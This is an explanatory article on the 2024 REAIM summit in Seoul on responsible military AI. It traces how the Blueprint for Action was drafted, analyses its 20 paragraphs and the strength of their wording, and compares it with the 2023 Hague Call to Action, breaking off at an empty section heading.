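# The 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI and its Blueprint for Action

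## What was the Seoul summit, and how did its text come about?

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in Seoul, South Korea, on 9 and 10 September 2024. Government delegates from 96 countries attended, together with people from industry, universities and civil society. At the closing session, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a text of 20 numbered paragraphs on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), called it a declarative document, meaning that states that endorse it declare political support but take on no legal obligation. The first summit was held in The Hague in February 2023, and another followed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments discussed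 civilian AI, was a separate event.

### Military AI and "responsible" use

Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) is the fullest public account of what states want from it, written by a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who attended all five meetings that prepared the summit. It sets out the uses that officials and experts described there. Software searches drone footage for possible targets, detects intrusions into computer networks, estimates when heavy artillery will need repair and helps manage ammunition stocks. Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend options, such as possible targets, to a human who decides. Some African navies already use AI against piracy, and some Latin American states rely on it for cyber defence because they are short of specialists.

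An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of the uses above fall outside that definition. Software that proposes targets leaves the attack to a person, so a rule about autonomous weapons would not cover it, although a bad recommendation can still get civilians killed. Brianna Rosen, who ran a panel in Seoul, wrote in the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that participants increasingly agreed the debate had focused on autonomous weapons for too long. The limits of military AI are harder to define. In some countries soldiers also guard borders and fight organised crime, as UNIDIR (2025) pointed out, while other governments use the term "military" only for the battlefield. The same surveillance program may therefore count as military AI in one country and as policing in another.

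States have not agreed on what "responsible" means either. Afina found no consensus at the consultations, although most regions shared some elements, including compliance with the law, accountability from design to use, and keeping people involved. After the summit, the South Korean foreign ministry gave a similar explanation of the term, which covered obeying international law, holding humans accountable, making systems reliable, keeping "appropriate" human involvement and making outputs easier to explain. None of this gives an outsider a threshold to measure against, and governments can interpret "appropriate" in many ways. Rosen called the principles the lowest common denominator and thought the idea of responsible AI was still contested, with democracies relying more on values than authoritarian governments do.

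The Blueprint is voluntary. Endorsing it required no ratification, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that formally consent to it, usually by ratification, and a state that breaks it is responsible for the breach under international law. Existing law still binds everyone, including international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, makes the case for a voluntary text in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Harjani argues that a treaty may be years away or may never come, and that managing military AI may in the meantime depend on forums like REAIM making certain behaviour normal.

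### From The Hague to Seoul

REAIM began when the Dutch parliament asked for an international dialogue on military AI, according to a letter from two ministers, the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025). Since 2016 a UN group of government experts had discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Netherlands and South Korea wanted a broader conversation that included companies, academics and campaigners, as RSIS explained. Dutch ministers describe REAIM and the autonomous-weapons talks as separate and complementary. South Korea was a natural partner because, according to the Dutch government's *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, it had been holding sessions on AI and security at its own annual forum. The two countries opened the first summit in The Hague on 15 February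 2023. The Dutch government (2023) counted about 2,000 participants and 80 national delegations over two days, and more than 50 states endorsed the resulting Call to Action. After the summit, the Dutch government told parliament it hoped the broad approach would in time contribute to stronger regulation.

### The regional consultations

Planning for a second text had begun by April 2023, when an internal memo from the Dutch government (2023) proposed holding regional workshops to involve more countries in the political follow-up, and taking a further concrete step in South Korea towards international norms. The Netherlands and South Korea jointly organised the workshops, which took place in the first half of 2024.

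| Region | Place | Date in 2024 | Regional co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore | 27 February | Singapore |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul | 23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi | 6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

The day before each in-person meeting, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, an organisation in Geneva, led participants through a forecasting exercise on practical cases, such as buying a surveillance system from abroad or making a military decision under time pressure in a tense situation. Officials then discussed the main challenges in their region, what helped or hindered cooperation, how international humanitarian law applied, and what should come next. Fifteen countries sent officials to Singapore.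 In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, a speech given at a lunch during the Seoul summit, Singapore's defence minister, Ng (2024), said that China and India were among them.

The Asian meeting focused on maritime uses, where autonomous functions are attractive because radio links to vessels far from shore are unreliable. Governments that buy such systems off the shelf from abroad wanted to test them rigorously in local conditions before accepting them. Some participants would ban uses with highly destructive effects and permit those meant only to "neutralize" an adversary, while others preferred to judge case by case and feared that blanket bans would deprive them of useful tools.

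Concerns about armed groups outside state control came up in every region, but they differed from one region to another. In Istanbul, officials asked how to hold such groups to account, and who would be responsible if a foreign contractor's system malfunctioned and nobody could trace the cause. Many there wanted a formal framework, either a treaty or a code of conduct. African officials in Nairobi prioritised local context and wanted a regional instrument, possibly before a global one, centred on human rights under the African Charter. They disagreed about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, networks and procedures leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use). Some ranked it among the gravest risks, while others thought it had little to do with Africa.

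In Santiago the organisers widened the agenda to policing and border security, because organised crime is a bigger problem in the region than war between states. Human rights law, which also applies in peacetime, mattered more there than in most other consultations. Brazil, Chile and Mexico concentrated on legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica, which has no army, concentrated on the political process. A third group favoured regulation but worried that prohibitions would limit what it could do against criminals who use AI themselves. Another complaint was that larger states helping small Caribbean states fight crime often use AI, and do so opaquely.

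Governments in Europe and North America disagreed over binding rules. Those in favour looked to the European Union's AI Act as a model. Those against feared overregulation and, as Afina reported, did not want even a document that might lead to a treaty. They would not have supported such a text, which partly explains why the Seoul outcome is voluntary.

At all five meetings, states disagreed about whether existing law is enough, whether talks belong inside the United Nations, and how much say companies should have. They shared a wish for training and expertise, especially in poorer countries, and some impatience with principles that nobody puts into practice. Afina's account should be read with a little care, because it is one attendee's summary, it seldom attributes a view to a named government, and the Netherlands and South Korea help fund the UNIDIR programme that published it.

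### Who wrote the Blueprint?

The hosts appear to have published no drafts of the Blueprint and no record of its negotiation, so it is not known which government proposed a given sentence or what others struck out. Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, gave the closest thing to an official explanation when he told the summit's ministerial roundtable that the consultations had put REAIM in a position to turn the Call to Action into detailed recommendations.

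The finished text fits that explanation. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint, has paragraphs on capacity-building and on regions' differing security concerns, and mentions regional legal instruments. Officials had raised all three points. But this overlap cannot show how much the consultations changed a draft, or whether the organisers would have included the same points anyway.

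The text probably changed little during the two days in Seoul. On the Monday, The Asia Business Daily's *Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) already named the document and reported that it was due to be adopted the next day. Any hard bargaining over the wording had most likely taken place between governments in the preceding weeks. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, credited the Blueprint to the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society, but without the drafts nobody can check how much the last three contributed.

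### The two days in Seoul

South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom hosted the summit. The foreign ministry's final count was 1,952 participants, including 38 ministerial-level officials, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article on the Korean news portal Daum. The United States and China both sent delegations. Russia was not invited, for the second time running, amid condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

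The summit had three plenary sessions, on what AI does to international peace and security, how to apply it responsibly and, on the second morning, how states might govern it in future. The opening panel included the head of South Korea's air force and the chief digital and AI officer of Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Sixty-two organisations also contributed to 47 breakout sessions, many of them far more specific than the plenary speeches. HCSS (2024), a research centre in The Hague that serves as secretariat to REAIM's expert commission, listed one on how Australia and France carry out legal reviews, in which a state checks that using a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful before adopting it. Another dealt with AI in nuclear command systems. In two further sessions, the "REAIM Talks", engineers and academics explained the technology to policymakers.

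Korean companies exhibited in the hotel lobby during the summit. The foreign ministry said this was partly to teach the firms about responsible use and partly to let them promote their products to foreign visitors. The exhibits included models of the KF-21, South Korea's home-built fighter jet. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, was uncomfortable that companies were selling systems in need of governance just outside a meeting where people accepted that governance would take years.

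Cho opened the summit with three requests, for assessment, application and "anchoring governance" (Cho, 2024, *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). First, he wanted enough shared understanding of the risks to set minimum guardrails. Second, he wanted practical measures such as legal review, safeguards against misuse, and ways to stop autonomous weapons making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. Third, he wanted governance quick enough to keep up with the technology and open to participants other than governments. He observed that the Geneva Conventions had come only after the world wars, and hoped to have norms for AI sooner. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, called military AI a "double-edged sword" and asked for thorough standards, while stressing how much it already added to operational capability.

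The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, similarly warned of lost human judgement and a lower threshold for violence, but told his colleagues that leaving an AI system unused can also have serious consequences for an armed force. He called for careful risk assessment by well-trained specialists. Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* that Brekelmans told Reuters the summit in The Hague had been about shared understanding and Seoul was moving towards action. By this he meant guidance on risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that make states less likely to misread one another. The Dutch government's 2025 letter to parliament also presents investment in military AI as a strategic necessity, given what the United States and China are spending.

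Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, announced that her country would work with the Netherlands and South Korea on the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. She also asked states to unite regionally as well as globally, a priority that African officials had voiced in Nairobi. The Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *CS Defence Leads Kenya Delegation at REAIM Summit 2024* (2024) likewise stressed local consultation.

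On the Tuesday, Cho chaired the ministerial roundtable, where representatives of more than 90 states presented their national views on priorities, concerns and cooperation. States endorsed the Blueprint at the closing session immediately afterwards. When Reuters filed its story that day, it was still unclear how many of the 96 delegations would endorse the text. Cho put the number at more than 60. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), he called the Blueprint a foundation and "just the beginning". It remained open for other states to join, and for companies, universities and civil society groups to declare their support.

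## What does the Blueprint for Action say?

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) opens with four short, unnumbered paragraphs. They describe AI as a technology that could transform every part of military affairs, from command and intelligence to training and supply, but that also brings humanitarian, legal and security risks. The last of them contains the phrase "we invite all stakeholders", which covers states, companies, universities and civil society groups, among others. Each of the 20 numbered paragraphs that follow completes that sentence with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize" or "commit". These paragraphs are grouped into three parts, on peace and security, implementation, and future governance. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the summit's three plenary sessions almost the same titles, so delegates discussed the subjects in the order of the text.

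The Blueprint for Action defines neither "AI" nor "the military domain". Its principles apply to any AI that an armed force uses, including, as Rosen noted for the Carnegie Council, in logistics, intelligence and decision-making. The wording is loose partly because it has to cover uses as different as missiles and maintenance scheduling.

### Peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6)

Paragraph 1 sets a general aim that military AI should maintain international peace and stability and not undermine them. According to paragraph 2, AI may give forces a better picture of their surroundings and make them more precise, which could help them follow international humanitarian law and spare civilians. This benefit is not certain, because a more precise weapon protects civilians only if the people using it choose the right targets. Paragraph 2 also says AI may support peacekeepers and help inspectors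 check whether states are keeping to arms control agreements.

Paragraph 3 of the Blueprint covers risks that come from design flaws or biased data within a system, from people who misuse it, or from the way AI applications interact with an ongoing conflict. The Blueprint also names four dangers between states, without explaining them: an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. In an arms race, governments rush systems into service because they expect their rivals to do the same. Miscalculation means misjudging an opponent, for instance when software mistakes an exercise for an attack. Escalation means that a clash grows beyond what either side wanted, which is more likely if machines react faster than officers can consult. The threshold for conflict falls when leaders find force easier to choose, perhaps because fewer of their own soldiers would be in danger.

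In his closing remarks, Cho mentioned a further risk, "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent", meaning a system that pursues something other than what its users wanted. Paragraph 3 contains no close match, although "unintended consequences" is broad enough to include it. Rosen thought the Blueprint as a whole still concentrated on the tactical level, meaning individual engagements, despite its references to escalation and the threshold for force.

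Paragraph 4 lists five uses that deserve "particular policy attention" because of their possible high impact:

- AI-enabled weapons
- decision-support systems for combat operations
- AI in cyber operations
- AI in electronic warfare, such as jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and radar
- AI in information operations, which try to influence what people believe

Militaries were already using decision-support systems in several conflicts by the time of the summit. According to The Conversation's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* (2024), Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to help decide which places and people to bomb. The systems processed data such as addresses, phone numbers and membership of chat groups. Critics questioned whether Lavender worked and whether its use was lawful, and worried especially about its training data and how it classified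 people as targets. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, also pointed to American use of such systems in Iraq and Syria.

Putting these systems on the list has little practical effect, however. The Blueprint says only that high-impact applications "could include" the five, and no later paragraph attaches a stricter duty to them. The same principles therefore apply to a program that proposes targets and one that orders spare parts. The Blueprint also has no specific rule for fully autonomous weapons. The word "autonomous" appears only in paragraph 19, in the names of other initiatives. Nor does the Blueprint call for negotiations on new international law to prohibit and restrict such weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which wants such law, criticised the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a separate text that the United States launched in 2023, for the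 same omission.

Paragraph 5 concerns weapons of mass destruction and includes a clause on human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. Paragraph 6 supports "robust control and security measures" to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI systems. The Blueprint does not define irresponsible actors, so the phrase could cover a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a government that other governments distrust. Paragraph 6 also states that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes. The two aims can conflict because armies and hospitals use many of the same chips and much of the same software, so blocking exports to one may deprive the other. The paragraph gives no method for deciding such cases.

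### Implementation (paragraphs 7 to 12)

The second part starts with the law. Paragraph 7 says AI applications "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law". It cites the UN Charter, which limits when states may use force, along with international humanitarian law and human rights law, and it allows for regional instruments. Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, standards, policies and, as appropriate, legislation.

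Paragraph 9 contains six principles, lettered (a) to (f). The Blueprint describes the list as "not exhaustive", so a government could in theory satisfy all six and still fall short of responsible use. According to The Conversation's article, some researchers call a technology responsible if it has fairness built into it, while others apply the word to the way people design, develop and use it. The six principles mostly follow the second approach, because they deal more with what people should do than with the properties of the software.

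**(a) Human-centric use.** AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric". In civilian policy, "human-centric" usually means that designers put people's needs and welfare first. The term is harder to apply to a weapon, because the operator, the civilians nearby and the enemy soldier have very different interests. Rosen used this sentence as an example of the lowest common denominator. A government would struggle to object to it or to show that another government had broken it.

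**(b) Legality.** Armed forces must apply AI in line with national and international law. This largely repeats paragraph 7 but adds a country's own rules, which may be stricter than its international obligations.

**(c) Human responsibility.** People remain responsible and accountable for their use of AI and its effects, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". A commander could not excuse an unlawful strike by saying that software recommended it. This is the clearest of the six principles, but it does not settle which person should answer for a failure. The operator may have followed the training, the commander may have relied on a test report, and the engineers may have built exactly what the ministry ordered, so investigators could conclude that none of them did anything wrong. Officials at the Istanbul consultation had raised a similar problem with foreign contractors.

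**(d) Reliability.** The Blueprint says reliable and trustworthy systems need "appropriate safeguards" to reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those of biased data. It sets no acceptable error rate and does not say who should judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A single figure would make little sense across all military AI, because a mistake in target recognition can kill people while one in a fuel forecast costs money. But the Blueprint could have asked each state to set its own limits for each type of system.

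**(e) Appropriate human involvement.** People need to stay involved in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including through "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Much of the argument about military AI concerns this point, but the wording here is among the vaguest in the text.

**(f) Understandable outputs.** Relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. Explaining an output means giving the reasons for it, and tracing it means reconstructing the data and steps that led to it. The Blueprint adds that efforts to improve explainability and traceability need to continue, which implies that the technology does not yet fully meet this standard.

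*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) shows how this last principle could work in practice. In one of its cases, an AI assistant helps to guard a military camp by watching for objects that cross the first security perimeter. The assistant highlights the paths that triggered an alert and displays the features that contributed most to its threat assessment: the number, speed and direction of the objects. If two things happen at once, the user sees live footage of both. The system keeps a log, and the user has to click on each report to confirm having noticed it. The user makes the decision and can bypass the assistant altogether, for example after a scout in the field reports by radio.

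Such a design makes it much easier to reconstruct events afterwards. The click is weaker evidence, because it proves that someone acknowledged an alert but not that they understood it. A tired guard may click through a long series of alerts without reading them. The word "trust" in the principle is also odd, because soldiers who trust a system more than its record justifies are themselves a danger. Although the drafters did not write this, the sensible reading is that outputs should be good enough to deserve trust.

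Paragraphs 10 and 11 set out the practical measures. Those in paragraph 10 are:

- international normative frameworks
- testing and evaluation
- verification, validation and accreditation, the checks that a system meets its specification, suits its intended task and has official approval for it
- national oversight
- continuous monitoring
- training programmes
- exercises
- better cyber security
- clear accountability frameworks

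Kate Conroy of the Queensland University of Technology quoted paragraph 10 in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) and concluded that tests have to include human operators, to make sure that people can use the systems responsibly. This is Conroy's interpretation, as the paragraph does not mention operators in testing. It fits well with the principle on understandable outputs, though, because testing the software alone cannot show whether personnel understand a system.

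Paragraph 11 encourages effective legal review procedures, confidence-building measures, steps to reduce risk, and exchanges of good practice among states. It also invites industry, universities and civil society to help, for instance by circulating case studies. On legal reviews, it only encourages the development of procedures and does not ask every state to review every system. Some commentators have overstated this. The Conversation's article described the Blueprint as proposing "universal legal reviews", and Rosen wrote that it affirmed that AI-enabled technologies should be subject to such reviews. Many states already have a treaty duty to review new weapons, as RSIS pointed out, but that duty comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, not from the Blueprint.

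The implementation part ends with paragraph 12, which assures governments and companies developing the technology that efforts on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research, development, experimentation and innovation, and "do not hamper" them. It is unclear whether this is a prediction or a condition. It is too optimistic as a prediction, because thorough testing takes time and a failed legal review ought to stop a project. If it is a condition, a defence ministry could use it to argue against any safeguard that slowed a programme down. The drafters probably wanted to reassure states that feared overregulation, a concern that European and North American officials had raised in the consultations.

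### Future governance (paragraphs 13 to 20)

The third part covers how states should continue the discussion. Paragraph 13 calls for a common understanding of what AI can and cannot do, and of its possible military uses. Paragraph 14 asks for an open and inclusive debate, because states are at different stages of adopting AI and have different security concerns. These requests are modest but still have some substance, because governments use the term "military" so differently.

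Paragraphs 15 and 16 cover capacity-building. The first aims to let developing countries participate fully in the discussions and to help them develop and use military AI responsibly. The second is a commitment to more international cooperation on closing "the knowledge gap". That phrase suggests training and expertise more than money or equipment, and the text contains no budget, fund or list of donors. Harjani objected to this omission in the RSIS commentary, arguing that the Blueprint cannot advance the governance of military AI unless countries commit resources.

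Under paragraph 17, states and others "need to engage in further discussions" on policies for collecting, storing, processing, exchanging and deleting data. Harjani thought this one of the three most promising points in the Blueprint, but also explained why progress will be hard. Institutions do not always connect their rules on data with their rules on AI. Military datasets are difficult for outsiders to evaluate because they are sensitive, and armed forces have no incentive to open them to scrutiny. Even if a government adopts an excellent data policy, outsiders may therefore be unable to confirm that it follows the policy.

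Under paragraph 18, governance should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic" so that it can keep up with the technology. Flexibility is useful because a rule written for one generation of software may make no sense for the next. But a government that opposes binding limits could quote the same words to support its position.

Paragraph 19 places the Blueprint among other efforts. It covers:

- the REAIM summits, their regional events and the REAIM Global Commission, the expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit
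- the US-led Political Declaration
- the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva
- the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and make recommendations
- the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller forum in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties
- General Assembly Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, on lethal autonomous weapons

The Blueprint says these initiatives should be "synergistic and complementary" and that it should not prejudice discussions elsewhere. The Global Commission's co-chair highlighted this complementarity in an op-ed on the HCSS website. This paragraph of the Blueprint gives states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons some assurance that REAIM will not replace the talks in Geneva. It does not support the treaty itself, since to "take note" of a resolution, in diplomatic language, implies neither approval nor disapproval.

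The last paragraph commits participants to continuing global and regional dialogue, though the Blueprint sets no deadlines for any action. The paragraph also describes responsible military AI as "a task of generations" that requires meaningful engagement with young people. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed youth programmes among the summit's side events.

### How strong is the wording?

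The verbs in diplomatic texts matter because governments negotiate over them and later cite them when accused of breaking a promise. The Blueprint's opening verbs fall into five groups.

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | What it invites stakeholders to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize, acknowledge, note | 2, 3, 4, 9, 13, 17, 18, 19 | Accept that something is true, exists or matters |
| Stress, emphasize, underscore | 5, 6, 8, 12, 14, 15 | Treat something as important |
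| Affirm | 1, 7 | Declare support for an aim or a rule |
| Encourage | 11 | Support certain activities |
| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | Promise future conduct |

Fourteen of the 20 paragraphs start by recognising or stressing a point. Even the six principles are introduced with "acknowledge", although their own wording is often firmer.

Only three paragraphs begin with "commit", and none of them limits what any system may do. Paragraph 10 lists many measures but commits states only to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on developing them. In paragraph 16 states commit to cooperating on capacity-building, and in paragraph 20 to continuing their discussions. A government could keep all three commitments by attending meetings and sharing some training, without testing, changing or withdrawing any weapon.

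Paragraph 10 can also be read more generously. The list follows the words "including through", and the long sentence leaves some doubt about what they refer to. They most naturally describe how to ensure responsible AI, which at least suggests that the endorsing states accept testing, oversight and training as suitable means. A campaigner or opposition politician could use that to ask a defence ministry what it had done. Even on this reading, the states do not promise to adopt the measures. Cho's closing speech supports the narrower reading, because he described developing measures for implementation as future work.

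Even "commit" is only part of an invitation, since it completes the phrase "we invite all stakeholders". The word has no force for a state that did not endorse the text or a company that never associated itself with it. But an endorsing state both issues the invitation and receives it as a stakeholder, so other governments can fairly expect it to accept.

Such wording can be deliberate. In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advised American negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in texts meant to create no legal obligation, and to prefer "should", "intend to" or "expect to". The Blueprint uses none of the three discouraged words and often uses "should". The guidance does not govern other countries, and it is not known whether anyone consulted it for Seoul. The office also suggested that an explicit disclaimer may be useful.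 The Blueprint has none, so its voluntary character has to be inferred from its wording and the circumstances, including the Korean ministry's description of it as declarative.

The Blueprint's strictest word, "must", occurs only twice, in paragraph 7 and in the principle on legality, both times about obeying existing law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has recently been working on how voluntary agreements relate to existing law. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, members wanted to make clear that joining a voluntary agreement does not release a state from that law. This explains how "must" can appear in a voluntary text.

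Voluntary texts may still have some indirect legal effect. Fife reported that some members of the commission thought non-binding agreements could count as evidence of how states interpret their treaties. On that view, the sentence about never transferring responsibility to machines might one day help lawyers interpret an older rule. The vaguer sentences would help much less.

### Qualifiers and missing definitions

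The word "appropriate" occurs eight times in the Blueprint, including four times in the phrase "as appropriate". In paragraph 8, that phrase lets each government decide whether it needs legislation. In paragraph 11, it lets companies and campaigners choose how far to take part. Paragraph 7 uses "as applicable" before its list of legal sources. Governments disagree about how far human rights law applies in wartime or outside their own territory, and this phrase lets each of them endorse the paragraph without giving up its position.

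The word "appropriate" matters most in the principle on "appropriate human involvement", because the Blueprint does not explain what involvement consists of. It could mean that a person must approve every attack, or that a person supervises a system that attacks by itself, with the power to stop it. A ministry could even argue that engineers and commanders were sufficiently involved when they programmed the weapon and chose where to release it. The Blueprint excludes none of these arrangements, although they differ greatly in how much a human knows about a particular target before the weapon strikes. It also does not specify how much time or information a person needs to make a real decision, so an officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds is still formally involved.

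The wording on the use of force is even looser. The Blueprint for Action calls for "appropriate measures that relate to" human judgement and control over the use of force, rather than requiring human control itself. A training course on judgement would count as such a measure, and so would a switch that lets an operator abort an attack. Two governments could therefore both claim to follow the principle even if one put a person in charge of every strike and the other only issued a manual.

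Official summaries can make the text sound stricter than it is. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the next summit, said the Blueprint outlines principles to ensure "meaningful human control". The Blueprint does not contain that phrase, and it uses the word "meaningful" only once, in the sentence about engaging with young people. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where its supporters generally use it to mean that a person has enough understanding, time and authority to decide about an attack.

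There is a reasonable case for leaving such terms open. Rosen reported that Giacomo Persi Paoli, who leads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that going too fast could drive many countries away. Requiring human approval of every attack might well have led some countries not to sign, and would have made little sense for defensive systems that have seconds to intercept a missile. Kenneth Payne of King's College London was less patient. At Rosen's panel in Seoul, he said that people discussing norms easily deal with simple matters, such as noting concern and the need for trust, but find it hard to go much further.

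Guidance on human involvement can be more specific than an undefined adjective without imposing one rigid rule. Pathways to Action, the outcome document of the A Coruña summit, lists considerations for deciding what kind and degree of human involvement is appropriate (REAIM, 2026). They include the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The list sets no minimum level of involvement, but an official who had to defend a particular arrangement would at least have to discuss the operator's training and fatigue.

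## What changed from the text agreed in The Hague in 2023?

The Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action agreed in The Hague. It names weapons, dangers, branches of law and safeguards that the Call to Action leaves out, and its wording on human responsibility is firmer. But its wording on data is softer, and it omits some of the Call to Action's franker passages, including a clause about how little time a human supervisor may have.

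### The Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has a short preamble and 25 numbered points. The preamble lists concerns that military AI systems might be unreliable, that human roles and liability were unclear, and that force might escalate unintentionally. Points 1 to 16 set out what the endorsing governments recognised or wanted. For example, they saw potential to reduce harm to civilians and a need for better knowledge of the technology, including some "myth busting".

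Points 17 to 25, under the heading "Our call to action", mostly address particular groups. Governments invited states to write national strategies and to build knowledge through research and training courses. They supported more research on how people and AI systems work together (human-machine teaming), asked universities and think tanks for practical solutions, and called on companies to promote responsible use.

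The 2023 summit mainly aimed to set an agenda. According to the Government of the Netherlands, participants wanted to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda and promote initiatives that contributed to it. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, a 2023 article by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, credited the summit with bringing the idea of "responsible AI", which the United States and NATO often used, to a larger group of states.

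The Call to Action does not contain the words "weapon", "nuclear" or "autonomous". But the Dutch government told parliament that the breakout sessions in The Hague covered autonomous weapon systems, drone swarms and nuclear command and control, among other subjects. It also said the text resulted from a year and a half of consultations with countries from every region, and from conversations with companies, academics and civil society. Leaving weapons out probably made it easier for such a varied group to agree, although the government did not give this as a reason.

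The table matches passages on the same subjects.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Point 6: governments "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible | 9(c): responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" |
| Human role | Point 12: "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | 9(e): measures relating to "human judgement and control over the use of force" |
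| Users' knowledge | Point 13: understand a system's characteristics and limitations | 9(f): understand, explain, trace and trust its outputs |
| Law | Preamble, 10 and 17: international law in general | 7: UN Charter, international humanitarian law, human rights law |
| Dangers between states | Preamble: "unintended escalation" | 3: arms race, miscalculation, escalation, lower threshold for conflict |
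| Weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | 5: proliferation and nuclear use |
| Testing | Point 8: too little before adoption may cause harm | 10: one of several measures for further discussion |
| Data | Point 10: safeguards "should be established" | 17: "further discussions" needed |
| Pace of adoption | Point 8: both late and premature adoption have costs | 12: work on responsible AI does not hamper innovation |
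| National policy | Point 19: invites states to develop it | 8: stresses its importance and adds legislation |
| Companies | Point 23: calls on them directly | 11: invites them, with others, to take part "as appropriate" |
| UN forums | None named | 19: several named |

### What Seoul added

The largest new subject is weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint covers the use of AI to help states or terrorist groups acquire these weapons, as well as human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The 2023 text does not cover either issue.

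The list of five high-impact uses in paragraph 4 is also new. Point 7 of the Call to Action recognised that different applications and military settings carry different risks, but gave no examples. Four of the five uses (decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations) correspond to items in Afina's list of applications from the regional consultations, although they were listed there as opportunities.

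Since 2023, the policy debate had also spread from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Palayer and Bruun thought reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine had made the issue pressing. The Blueprint's drafters were probably responding to the same events.

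The Blueprint discusses conflict risks in more detail than the Hague preamble, which gave them a single phrase. Officials at the consultations had worried that AI could lower the barriers to using force and lead to miscalculation and then escalation, especially where tension was already high. Their examples included a false alarm from an early-warning system. Paragraph 3 follows this reasoning closely enough to suggest a connection, but nobody can confirm one without the drafts.

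The Call to Action refers only to "international law" and "international legal obligations", while the Blueprint names international humanitarian law, the UN Charter and human rights law. This changed no state's obligations, but it did add an explicit mention of human rights to a text about armed forces. Latin American and African officials had stressed human rights law in the consultations, and their views may have influenced the wording.

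The Blueprint's references to legal reviews and confidence-building measures are also new. The closest provision in the Call to Action is point 14, in which governments promoted exchanges of good practice to help them understand one another's national policies. Both texts mention testing, but the Call to Action does so in a warning about adopting AI without enough of it. According to the Dutch government, academics at the Hague summit already considered validation, verification and testing in many environments necessary because so much depends on context. The Blueprint was the first REAIM outcome document to list such procedures, 19 months later.

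Paragraph 6, on keeping harmful systems away from irresponsible actors, reflects a concern about fairness that Afina also recorded. Officials did not want controls to work against states with few resources, for which cheap and open-source AI is especially valuable. But the Blueprint protects fair access only for non-military purposes, so the paragraph gives no assurance to poorer countries that want affordable AI for their armed forces.

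The Call to Action mentions "international initiatives" without naming any, while paragraph 19 of the Blueprint lists several UN forums. Officials at the consultations had wanted to know what each forum was for, so that the forums would not compete. Paragraph 19 says the initiatives should complement one another but does not divide the work between them.

### Responsibility and control

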